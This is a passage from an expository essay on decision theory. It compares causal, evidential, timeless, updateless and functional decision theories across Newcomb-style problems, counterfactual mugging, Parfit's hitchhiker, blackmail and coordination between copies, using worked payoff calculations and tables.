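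The assumption that she cares about the real person's money is more doubtful. A simulated agent will presumably cease to exist soon after choosing. If she cares only about what happens to her, her choice therefore matters to her only if she is real. She should then choose as if she were real, and CDT again favours taking both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a blog post that presents the same case for one-boxing, acknowledges that the argument may fail for this reason.

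Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent. He argues that who you are changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for people very like herself would have no reason to care about her own future. This seems too quick, because people usually expect to experience their own futures, while a simulation that is about to end can't expect to enjoy the real person's million. A selfish FDT agent avoids the issue, since she benefits from the copy's having taken one box if she is real, and loses nothing by taking one box if she is the copy.

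The CDT agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from reality. If she knows that the simulated room has blue walls and the real room has red ones, then when she sees red walls, she knows she is real and takes both boxes. An FDT agent still takes only one box, provided the colour of the walls doesn't affect her reasoning, because her choice and the simulation's would still vary together.

Exact simulation of a human being may be impossible. Neal notes that, according to quantum physics, nobody can duplicate a person's complete physical state without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy would choose as the person does. A program on a digital computer would be easy to copy, but it is unclear whether two computers running it in identical surroundings would produce two conscious beings or one. The CDT agent's *q* is based on the assumption that there are two.

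Another objection is that the argument changes the problem. In Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually state it, the agent knows that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, but someone who may be a simulation doesn't know this. Neal accepts that one could exclude simulations on these grounds, though he thinks near-perfect prediction would then be impossible. His argument therefore doesn't support taking one box when the agent is certain that its contents are already settled.

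### Predictors that simulate no one

The CDT agent's reason for one-boxing disappears if the predictor can predict her choice without simulating a person. For example, the predictor might study the agent's program and prove a theorem about what it will do. The proof doesn't simulate anyone, so *q* is zero and the CDT agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent takes one box, since the predictor would have proved a different theorem if her function had a different output.

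A predictor might also use a coarse model that sorts people by, say, education and past choices. Neal argues that two-boxing is right in such cases. As with the predictor who relies on nationality, FDT also recommends two-boxing unless the model is good enough to capture the agent's reasoning.

Neal thinks that coarse models can never be nearly perfect, because a chance memory or a broken pencil lead might change someone's mind. If so, near-perfect prediction always involves simulation, and CDT already recommends one-boxing in the cases where one-boxing seems most attractive. Neal's claim about coarse models is plausible for people who waver, but less so for someone who reliably follows a known theory. Anyone who has read Joyce's defence of two-boxing can make a good guess, without simulating his thoughts, about which boxes he would take, and the calculation that leads an FDT agent to take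 one box is only a few lines long.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, relies on Lewis's comparison of predictors with replicas to argue that a theory should treat predictions and simulations alike. A causal decision theorist can answer that they differ, because the agent might be the simulation but can't be a theorem. (Neal finds it strange that Lewis recommended prediction by replica without noticing that he might be the replica.)

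Cooper and colleagues suggest removing the difference by having the agent identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, including a prediction in the predictor's mind. CDT could then recommend one-boxing even when there is no literal simulation. But it is hard to see what it would mean for her to be 50% confident that she is a prediction. In the most general version of their approach, infinitely many sets of credences fit the same problem, and Cooper and colleagues openly look for beliefs that would justify the best policy. Arguably, beliefs about who and where one is should depend on evidence instead.

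### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In the problems so far, the predictor could work out what the agent would do, but the agent couldn't work out the prediction. The "agent simulates predictor" problem, which Drescher posed and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev later formalised, gives the agent more computing power than the predictor. She can run the predictor's entire computation before she chooses, while the predictor can't simulate her and relies on general reasoning about how she makes decisions.

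This extra power appears to hurt her. Once she has computed the prediction, she knows what is in box B and gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her and leaves box B empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on a research forum, proves that this happens to one kind of UDT agent. She searches for a proof that one of her acts leads to $1,001,000, then does the same for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, in that order. She performs the first act for which she finds a proof, and takes both boxes if she finds none. Her proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and can be extremely long.

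The predictor can search only much shorter proofs, but uses the stronger axioms of standard set theory, from which it follows that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. The predictor fills box B only after finding a proof that the agent will take one box. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. The agent can trace the predictor's computation step by step, so she can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. This is the first thing she looks for, so she takes both.
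2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,000. She can't find a proof of a higher payoff, because she would act on it, get less than it promised, and so have proved something false. She again takes both.
3. The predictor's axioms allow a short proof of the first two steps. The predictor therefore finds a proof that she will take both boxes, and leaves box B empty.

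She gets $1,000. The post also describes what happens if the two exchange methods, so that she has the stronger axioms but can search only short proofs. She can no longer trace the predictor's computation, but she can prove that everything the predictor proves is true. This lets her show that the predictor will expect one-boxing if and only if she takes one box. She can therefore prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and can't prove that anything yields more, so she takes one box and finds it full.

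The first agent may not be making a mistake. A commenter on the post points out that she can't prove from her axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so arguably she has no reason to trust the prediction and is right to take both boxes. This excuse applies only to the formal model, since in the informal problem she knows that the predictor is reliable. The commenter also finds it worrying that she can prove that taking one box yields nothing but can't prove that it yields a million.

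UDT doesn't condition on observations, which was supposed to prevent this kind of loss. But the agent learned what is in the box by calculation rather than by observation, and UDT as Dai formulated it doesn't require her to disregard what she can calculate. FDT doesn't clearly avoid the problem either, because its formula takes the graph of dependencies as given and doesn't specify whether a prediction she has already computed should still have an arrow from her decision.

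### Choosing a policy before thinking too hard

One proposed solution is for the agent to decide how to act before she has done enough thinking to know the prediction. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses a "logical inductor", a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. If the agent can run it for *n* steps, she first runs it for far fewer, such as the logarithm of *n*, and uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy, which is a rule for how to act on whatever she works out later. She then completes the remaining steps and follows the policy.

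The predictor in this version can run fewer steps than the agent but more than she uses to choose her policy, so it can work out which policy she picks. When she picks it, she doesn't know what the prediction will be, but she can see that it depends on her policy, so she chooses to take one box predictably. She can compute the prediction later, but she still takes one box because she is following that policy. If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is at least 95% likely, she can do slightly better by taking one box just over 95% of the time.

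It is hard to decide how early the agent should choose the policy. Her beliefs may at first be too poor for her to recognise that she is facing a predictor, but if she waits too long she may already know the prediction. Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" because he offers no principle for choosing the moment and shows only that the method works in the long run, as *n* grows.

His example of an agent built to plant flowers shows how early an agent may have to choose its policy. Her creator examined her code and ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. She would rather not plant them, but never having existed would be worse for her. The method makes her plant them only if she chooses her policy before she can infer that she exists, which is impossible if she has information about her own existence from the start.

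In a later comment, the researcher Martín Soto argued that no general solution is possible. An agent can choose her policy too early, when she has learned too little, or too late, when she has learned too much. She can't tell which information she would be better off without unless she has already thought about it or happens to start with the right beliefs. Making a sequence of policy choices, each with somewhat more computation than the last, protects better against learning too much but gives the crude initial beliefs more influence.

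Choosing early also doesn't help with the Troll Bridge problem, in which an agent wants to cross a bridge that a troll will blow up if she crosses only as a random experiment. Demski sketches a proof, which he says he hasn't checked in detail, that she eventually concludes crossing is always a bad idea, however slowly the time she spends choosing a policy grows with *n*. It is also not known how two such agents would behave towards each other if one chose her policy earlier than the other.

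## Updating on observations, or not

An agent who can simulate her predictor loses money because she works out too much, but an agent can also lose money by observing too much, depending on how she uses her observations. Followers of CDT and EDT update, or condition, on their observations before they compare options. They discard every possibility that the observations rule out and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. TDT keeps this step in some form, while UDT and FDT leave it out.

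### Dai's updateless agent

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) imagines an agent that is a computer program, S, and can read its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and everything it has sensed, and must return an output. To compare two outputs, it works out what would be different if S returned one instead of the other on input X.

Any program that calls S with input X would receive a different answer and might run differently from then on. So might a program that calls some other subroutine whose output always matches S's, or matches part of it. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this sort, with the agent running somewhere inside it. She doesn't know which program her universe is, so she has a list of candidate world-programs and preferences about how they run. In the simplest case, she gives each world-program a fixed weight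 and assigns a utility to each way it could run. Her rule is then:

**UDT:** choose the output *y* that maximises the sum, over all world-programs, of weight × expected utility if S returns *y* on input X

The weights are the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before she observed anything. Her input doesn't change them. It only tells her which calls to S she is now answering. If a world-program never runs S on input X, and doesn't depend on the answer in any other way, it runs identically whatever she returns. She can leave it out of the comparison, but she has no need to set its weight to zero and rescale the others. (This first version, UDT1, picks an output only for the input received. Dai's later version, UDT1.1, picks outputs for all possible inputs together, and the next section compares the two.)

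Dai left two major problems open. The agent needs a way to judge how a program would run if S returned something it doesn't actually return, and Dai simply assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that makes these judgments. Her preferences about programs also need to faithfully reflect what she wants in the physical world. So the 2009 theory defined what an updateless agent should maximise without fully explaining how she could compute it.

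### How evidence still counts

An agent who never changes her weights can still act on what she observes, though she may sound unable to learn. In 2010, cousin_it posted *Another attempt to explain UDT* on LessWrong, the online forum where Dai had published the theory. Vaniver, who defended FDT against MacAskill nine years later, objected that a blackjack player shouldn't have to think about the cards she drew in other universes. In reply, cousin_it pointed out that the way she plays this hand doesn't affect games in which she holds other cards. Those games add the same constant to the total for every option, so she can ignore them.

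Dai illustrates the point with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. The balls can come out in 10! orders, each with the same weight.

Suppose the first ball is red. Half of all the orders begin this way, and among these the second ball is red in 4/9 and white in 5/9. If the agent's answer to the input "red" is *p*, that answer contributes

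1/2 × (4/9 × log *p* + 5/9 × log(1 − *p*))

to her average score. The orders that begin with a white ball contribute an amount that doesn't depend on *p*. An agent who updates would discard those orders and double the weight of the others, which removes the factor of 1/2 and changes nothing else. Either way, the best answer is *p* = 4/9, the proportion of red balls left in the urn. In Dai's sample run, where the first two balls are red, the agent's first three predictions are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, just as a Bayesian's would be.

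Updating is a shortcut that works whenever the agent's response to what she has seen doesn't affect what would have happened in the possibilities she has ruled out. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) describes UDT as choosing whatever maximises expected utility under the prior, instead of under the updated probabilities. If a game contains only chance events and a single player who never forgets anything, she can reach the same choices by updating at each move. The shortcut can fail when the game also contains what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", which are mechanisms whose behaviour depends on how the player would act in some situation, whether or not she ever reaches it.

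In another of Vaniver's examples, someone offers to sell you a lottery ticket that you know has lost. You shouldn't buy it just because he might have made you the same offer had it won. A UDT agent wouldn't buy it either, because buying a ticket she knows has lost gains her nothing in the worlds where it wins. The case would be different if the seller gave winning tickets only to people he predicted would buy losing ones.

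### Counterfactual mugging

That altered lottery is close to a problem called counterfactual mugging, which Dai used as the first test of UDT. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin, and the agent has $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks her for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only after predicting that she would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads. Should she pay? With a perfect predictor, her final balances are:

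| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Agent who would refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent who has updated knows that the coin landed heads, so only the first column matters to her, and she refuses after comparing $0 with $100. A UDT agent still gives each column a weight of one half, so she compares $5,050 with $100 and pays.

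An agent's answer to the input "heads" can affect a world where the coin landed tails, because the predictor in that world has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing heads.

The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Let *m* be the amount by which a disposition to pay raises the probability that she predicts payment. The disposition gains an expected *m* × $10,000 if the coin lands tails and costs $100 if it lands heads. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the disposition is worthwhile whenever *m* is above 0.01, or one percentage point.

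CDT and EDT both lead to refusing to pay, so LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* calls them dynamically inconsistent. Before the toss, a follower of either theory who expected a perfect predictor to predict her choice later would pay up to $4,950 for a binding promise to pay on heads. Without that promise, she would refuse to pay when the coin landed heads a few minutes later.

A TDT agent also refuses, although she accepts that the prediction varies with her output. In her graph, an arrow runs from her decision computation to the prediction, but none runs to the coin. She has seen the coin land heads, and she holds that fixed whichever output she imagines. The prediction affects her money only after tails, so she compares paying $0 with paying $100. An FDT agent's graph has the same arrows, but she doesn't condition on how the coin landed, so she gets the same averages as the UDT agent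 and pays.

Yudkowsky had designed TDT so that the agent keeps what she knows about the coin, and he found UDT "even stranger" than his own theory. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* he interprets UDT as putting a "never-updated weighting" on all possible universes. As he understood it, the agent even counts instances of herself that a predictor imagines in universes she could rule out by arithmetic, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3.

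One reason to care about the average even after learning that the coin landed heads is that the weights aren't beliefs about which world is real. cousin_it compares the agent to a program sorting the list (1, 3, 2). The program is in every world that runs it on that list, and there is no further fact about which of them it is really in. The same holds for physical theories that make identical predictions. Suppose that pressing a button would hurt a person inside a sealed box, unless the laws of nature make an exception for that one box. A UDT agent doesn't need to settle which laws are true to decide against pressing the button, because worlds with simpler laws, in which pressing it does harm, have more weight.

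AlephNeil gives a more explicit argument. It assumes that there is no objective present and no self that persists through time, that a functionally identical automaton is no different in principle from you, and that every outcome of a chance event occurs in some parallel universe. If so, the predictor's forecast might as well be another choice of yours, made with the same information. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a game in which you act in both branches, and paying in one earns you $10,000 in the other.

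Few people accept all four of these claims, and someone who thinks that the tails world never existed can reject the argument. Dai's framework allows for a weaker defence, in which the weights express how much the agent cares about each world-program, so a UDT agent pays because she still cares about the world where the coin landed tails. This makes sense of her choice, but someone who stops caring about that world once she sees heads gets no reason to pay from it. One could still offer her the argument from precommitment, but that is a clearer case for being an agent who pays than for paying.

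### Parfit's hitchhiker

The agent's decision doesn't affect how the coin lands, but in other problems it does affect what she observes, and the case for disregarding the observation is then more intuitive. Yudkowsky and Soares take the best-known example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city, on condition that she withdraws $1,000 there and hands it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. She wakes up safe in the city and must decide whether to pay.

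A follower of CDT sees nothing more to gain from the driver and keeps the money. A follower of EDT does the same because, given that she has arrived, learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

An FDT agent compares the two outputs as they looked before she was rescued:

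- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She pays, and so would a UDT agent. Both know they are in the city. They use that fact to identify the question they face, which is what to do on arriving safely, and then pick the answer that does best on average.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. The agent then sees the $1,000,000 in box B.

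A follower of CDT or EDT conditions on what she sees, compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. A predictor who knows this will usually have left box B empty, so she rarely gets the chance to take $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this problem to show what an FDT agent does with an observation. Her graph has two function nodes, one for what FDT returns when box B is full and one for what it returns when box B is empty. The prediction determines what she sees, and therefore which of the two nodes controls her body. On seeing the million, she intervenes on the "full" node. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the two outputs are worth:

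- One box on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + *q* × $10
- Both boxes on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + *q* × $990

An agent who sees an empty box has no reason to leave the thousand behind, so *q* is 1 and the totals are $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. An agent who sees the million dollars therefore takes one box. She evaluates taking both by imagining a scenario in which the box was probably empty and a different function node was in control.

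The published calculation contains two slips. It prints $10,010 as "$110,00". More seriously, the formula for this problem includes the condition "OBS = full", meaning the agent has observed a full box. If she applied that condition after setting her output, she would be certain of the million in both scenarios, would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and would take both boxes. Neither the figures nor the general definition of FDT includes the condition, so it doesn't belong there.

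Yudkowsky and Soares argue that taking one transparent box is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. Subtracting $1,000 from each payoff in the transparent problem and adding $1,000,000 to each payoff in the desert makes the two problems match. The right choice is better by $979,010 in both. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people vividly picture money left on the table in one case and death in the desert in the other, or that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that depend so much on framing.

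This conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens the hitchhiker as an argument for FDT. If people favour paying because they think one should keep promises and repay kindness, their intuition is moral and does not support a theory about how a purely selfish agent should use her observations. When the moral element is removed, the most common view is that she should take both boxes.

A better argument concerns the value of information. Economists usually hold that free information can't be expected to make a rational agent worse off, since she can always ignore it. But a follower of EDT expects $990,000 when box B is opaque and only $11,000 when it is transparent. She would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold if the predictor took it into account. A follower of CDT would pay nothing, because she takes both boxes either way. An FDT agent doesn't need a blindfold, since she already chooses as she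 would have wanted to before looking. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT agents never assign a negative value to information. This is right for observations in these problems, though an agent who learns the prediction by computing it may still be worse off for knowing it.

### Mechanical blackmail

Disregarding an observation looks less attractive when the observation is a threat. In a case devised by Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

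CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. This makes them good targets, and both would pay beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent intervenes on the node for her response to such a letter. If the output is "pay", the letter comes and she loses $1,000, but if it is "refuse", no letter comes and she loses nothing, so she refuses and never receives one.

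The more interesting case is a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that she always blackmails people who would pay, and that with probability *e* she wrongly expects a person who would refuse to pay. The expected losses are:

- Pay: $1,000
- Refuse: *e* × $1,000,000

Refusing is better when *e* × 1,000,000 is less than 1,000, which means when *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, where refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses. They also say that she pays if the rate is 0.011%, but that can't be right, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100.

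FDT agents do give in to some threats. Let *a* be the chance that someone who would pay receives a letter, and *b* the chance that someone who would refuse receives one. Refusing is better only when *b* is less than a thousandth of *a*. If the sender chooses recipients at random, without considering how they will respond, *a* and *b* are equal. An FDT agent then pays, because her refusal would not deter anyone.

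### Two readings of TDT

A TDT agent clearly refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Her choices in Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem and blackmail problems are less clear, because published accounts differ over how TDT treats an observation that is a consequence of the agent's output.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that the agent recomputes such observations. If she already knows something that follows from her output, she works out what it would have been had her output been different. In his example, a hitchhiker who has reached the city reasons that if she had decided not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert, so refusing still looks worse. He adds that she needs no promise or earlier resolution, and that she pays even if the driver predicted her without her knowledge, provided she has good reason to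 believe this was a prediction and not just a guess. By the same reasoning, she takes only one of the transparent boxes and refuses the blackmailer. His proposed repair for Drescher's problem with the digit of pi also relies on recomputing.

In *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), Daniel Hintze writes TDT's formula so that the probability of each outcome is conditional on what the agent has observed. The natural interpretation is that she holds the observation fixed while she compares outputs. She is then certain of being in the city whether she pays or refuses, so she keeps her $1,000. She also takes both transparent boxes and pays the blackmailer.

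| | TDT, holding the observation fixed | TDT, recomputing consequences | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

The notation is compatible with both interpretations. Someone can sensibly believe "Given that I am in the city, I would have died if my output had been 'refuse'". She uses her location as evidence about the actual world, and doesn't carry it over into the world she imagines. Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals works this way. One first uses the evidence to learn about background circumstances, then changes the variable of interest and recomputes everything downstream. If Hintze's formula has that meaning, it agrees with Yudkowsky's account.

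Holding the observation fixed has another drawback in the XOR blackmail problem. A TDT agent who holds the letter fixed pays, as an EDT agent does, because paying seems to guarantee a house without termites. Yudkowsky designed TDT to avoid treating news of an outcome as control over it, so recomputing better fits both what he wrote and what he aimed for.

A TDT agent who recomputes still isn't updateless. She revises only what follows from her output and keeps everything else she has learned, including how a coin landed. She seems to keep what she has learned about a predictor's mistakes too. Suppose the blackmailer has an error rate of 0.09%, and a TDT agent who is confident she will refuse receives a letter. She can infer that the blackmailer has made a mistake. The mistake isn't a consequence of her output, so she holds it fixed. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000,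 which is a strong reason to pay. But once she expects to pay, the letter is no longer evidence of a mistake, and refusing looks better again. An FDT agent avoids this instability because she judges both outputs by the prior. She refuses even when she can tell from the letter that the blackmailer was wrong about her and knows that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

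## Choosing single actions or whole policies, and how the theories compare

UDT and FDT agents gave the same answers in every problem in the last section. But an agent who doesn't update on her observations can still do badly if her responses to different observations aren't coordinated. Dai discovered in 2010 that his original theory, now called UDT1, has this weakness. An agent who follows it picks an action only for the observation she has made. In his revised version, UDT1.1, she picks a policy, which is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions.

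### Two copies who must differ

In Dai's example, someone copies an agent and tells one copy that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2. Each must pick A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing otherwise.

A UDT1 agent who receives the input "1" compares returning A with returning B. To do this, she has to work out what copy 2 would return in each case. They run the same program, but on different inputs, so it isn't obvious whether their outputs should match. Dai considers both possibilities:

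- Suppose that copy 1's returning A implies that copy 2 returns A. By symmetry, B implies B. The copies then always match and get nothing.
- Suppose instead that A implies B. By symmetry, B implies A. Both options now look as if they are worth $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and needs some way to break the tie, such as alphabetical order. She returns A. Copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also returns A, so they get nothing.

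Treating copy 2's choice as a separate event, equally likely to go either way, doesn't help. Each option is then worth $5, and the copies again break the tie in the same way, so they win nothing. If each tossed a coin, they would differ half the time and average $5 each, half of the $10 available to each.

A person with the number 1 would probably pick A and trust her copy with the number 2 to pick B. Several readers gave Dai this answer. He replied that the right choice was easy to see, and that he was looking for a procedure that would find it in this and any other problem. In a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*, the opening post of a later series on the theory, he explains that he had assumed UDT1 would coordinate an agent's outputs automatically because it accounts for the logical correlations between her instances.

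### The formulas for UDT1 and UDT1.1

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes both versions in one notation:

- X is the input the agent receives, Y is a possible output, and f is a mapping that gives an output for every possible input.
- E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each world-program on the agent's list. An execution history is a full record of how a program runs.
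- U(E) is the utility of having the world-programs run in that way. (The fixed weights on worlds from the last section are part of U.)
- M is the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unexplained. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X. M(f, E) is the probability that they would do so if she implemented the mapping f.

The two rules are then:

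**UDT1:** on input X, return the output Y that maximises the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

**UDT1.1:** find the mapping f that maximises the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) × U(E), and then return f(X)

A UDT1 agent uses her input to identify which output she is choosing, while a UDT1.1 agent doesn't need the input until she has compared the mappings. As McAllister notes, the UDT1.1 agent could do the calculation once, remember the best mapping, and look up her answer whenever an input arrives.

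Dai's problem has one world-program, which runs the agent twice, and there are four possible mappings:

| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

A UDT1.1 agent doesn't have to guess how copy 2's output would vary with copy 1's, because each mapping specifies both. The last two rows still tie, but both copies go through the same list and break the tie by the same rule, so they choose the same row and each takes the action it assigns her. Under UDT1, breaking ties by the same rule made both copies choose the same action when they needed to choose different ones.

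A suitable M would let UDT1 succeed as well. Suppose that copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 then values A at $20 and B at nothing, copy 2 values them the other way round, and they get the money. Both certainties turn out to be correct. But the opposite certainties would have worked equally well, and nothing in the problem favours one pair over the other. Whoever wrote this M would have had to solve the problem first, because UDT1 doesn't supply a way to find the right choices.

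UDT1 fails here because the copies receive different inputs. Suppose two copies receive the same input and win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. A UDT1 agent imagines both outputs changing together, so she presses button 2. Now suppose an experimenter tells each copy which button to press, and the instructions may differ. They win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does. Yet a UDT1 agent who acts only on payoffs she can prove may be unable to choose, because the payoff also depends on how her copy responds to a different instruction. A UDT1.1 agent can prove that the policy of always obeying yields $500. An agent who used probabilities would obey unless she thought that doing so made her copy less likely to obey. How often UDT1 fails depends on how M works,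 which nobody has specified.

UDT1.1 guarantees coordination only between agents with the same program and preferences. If the two players in Dai's problem had different programs, they might list the mappings in different orders, and one might choose the third row while the other chose the fourth. Both would then return the same letter. Dai had hoped that agents with different preferences could reach fair outcomes by reasoning about how their decisions correlate, but this reasoning had failed to coordinate even one agent with her own copy. He suggested that it might be necessary to directly specify a fair way of merging preferences.

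### Good policies and locally best actions

An agent's outputs may match and still be the wrong choice. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two answers differ.

Obviously she should say "$20" in both cases, and under UDT1.1 she does. But suppose that a UDT1 agent sees heads and thinks that, with probability *r*, she would have said "$10" on tails. If she treats that answer as fixed, her options are worth:

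- Say "$10": *r* × $10
- Say "$20": (1 − *r*) × $20

She says "$10" whenever *r* is above two thirds. If she has the same expectation when she sees tails, she says "$10" then too, so her belief about herself turns out to be true and she loses $10.

*UDT1.01* describes this as a game whose players are the versions of an agent who make different observations, all with the same payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own move. Saying "$10" on both heads and tails is a Nash equilibrium, since changing only one answer would reduce the payout to nothing. A UDT1 agent who takes her other responses as given can get stuck there, whereas a UDT1.1 agent compares whole combinations of moves and so finds the best one.

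Comparing whole policies takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent acts at each of *n* steps, with two available actions, and receives one of two observations between steps. There are 2^*n* − 1 possible histories of observations, and her policy must specify an action for each. With five steps there are 31 histories and about 2.1 billion policies. With ten steps, the number of policies has 308 digits. No general shortcut exists, because a predictor could reward one particular policy and punish every other. The series that begins with *UDT1.01* therefore looks for restrictions on the environment that would make the search manageable.

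The choice between actions and policies also arises for agents who do update. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) considered agents who act repeatedly and learn something after each act. They found two natural ways to extend EDT, since the agent can treat either her next action or her entire policy as evidence about hidden facts. CDT has only one natural extension, because a CDT agent doesn't treat her choices as evidence about hidden facts.

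### Which version FDT is

An agent who follows FDT's published formula uses her observation only to identify which node to set, and doesn't condition on it. She sets only that node and leaves her responses to other observations as they were. FDT is like UDT1 in this respect. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies, but that the difference matters only in "certain multi-agent dilemmas", none of which they discuss.

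The transparent version of Newcomb's problem illustrates what the policy version changes. With the published formula, an agent who saw a full box needed a probability *q* that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. A policy already specifies both responses, so *q* drops out:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
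| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. The published formula leads to the same choices, because taking one box when you see the million is better for every value of *q*.

Participants in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, an online discussion of the paper, disputed the footnote. One called the published theory a downgrade from UDT because it lacks Dai's repair, and said the repair can matter even with a single agent. Soares replied that he knew of no case where it mattered without "some sort of multi-agent coordination".

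Another participant offered an example. An agent will learn whether some mathematical quantity is 0 or 1, and then choose action 0 or action 1. A predictor who has her source code, but doesn't know the quantity, forecasts, for each value, the probability that she will choose action 1. Her payoff is the forecast for the case where the quantity is 0, minus 100 times the square of the difference between the two forecasts. If she would always choose action 0, her payoff is 0. If she would always choose action 1, it is 1. But if she expects to choose action 0 in one case, switching to action 1 in the other reduces her payoff to −99 or −100. An agent who selects single actions can therefore be stuck with a payoff of 0, even though no one else is making a choice.

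Dai's two-copy problem can also be rewritten for one person. She might wake with no memory on two consecutive days, first in a red room and then in a blue one, and win $100 if she presses different buttons. Or she might wake once, while a predictor works out which button she would have pressed in a room of the other colour. The winning policy is the same in each version. The footnote is right only if her later self, or a predictor's model of her, counts as another agent. That usage is defensible, but readers could easily take the footnote to mean that a person on her own never needs a policy.

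Soares also said that much of what he had once credited to choosing policies actually comes from not conditioning on observations. For example, an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer because of the effects of her refusal in possibilities that the letter has ruled out. She can judge this by considering only her response to the letter. In a similar case on LessWrong, Alice says that she will hunt down and beat up anyone who steals from her. If Bob steals something small, carrying out the threat only adds to Alice's loss, so a CDT agent in her place lets it go. A UDT agent may carry it out if people rarely steal from someone who would predictably retaliate. Let *L* be her loss from a theft and *K* her further loss from retaliating. Being someone who retaliates is better when (probability of theft if she would retaliate) × (*L* + *K*) is less than (probability of theft if she wouldn't) × *L*.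 Only one of her responses is in question, so UDT1 gives the same answer as UDT1.1.

### A guard and an inmate

The blog post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that the published formula fails the self-endorsement test that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to CDT. Someone clones a deterministic agent and randomly makes one of the pair a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns her own role, and they then play a prisoner's dilemma in which the guard always gets one point more than an inmate would in the same position. Each cell gives the inmate's payoff first:

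| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

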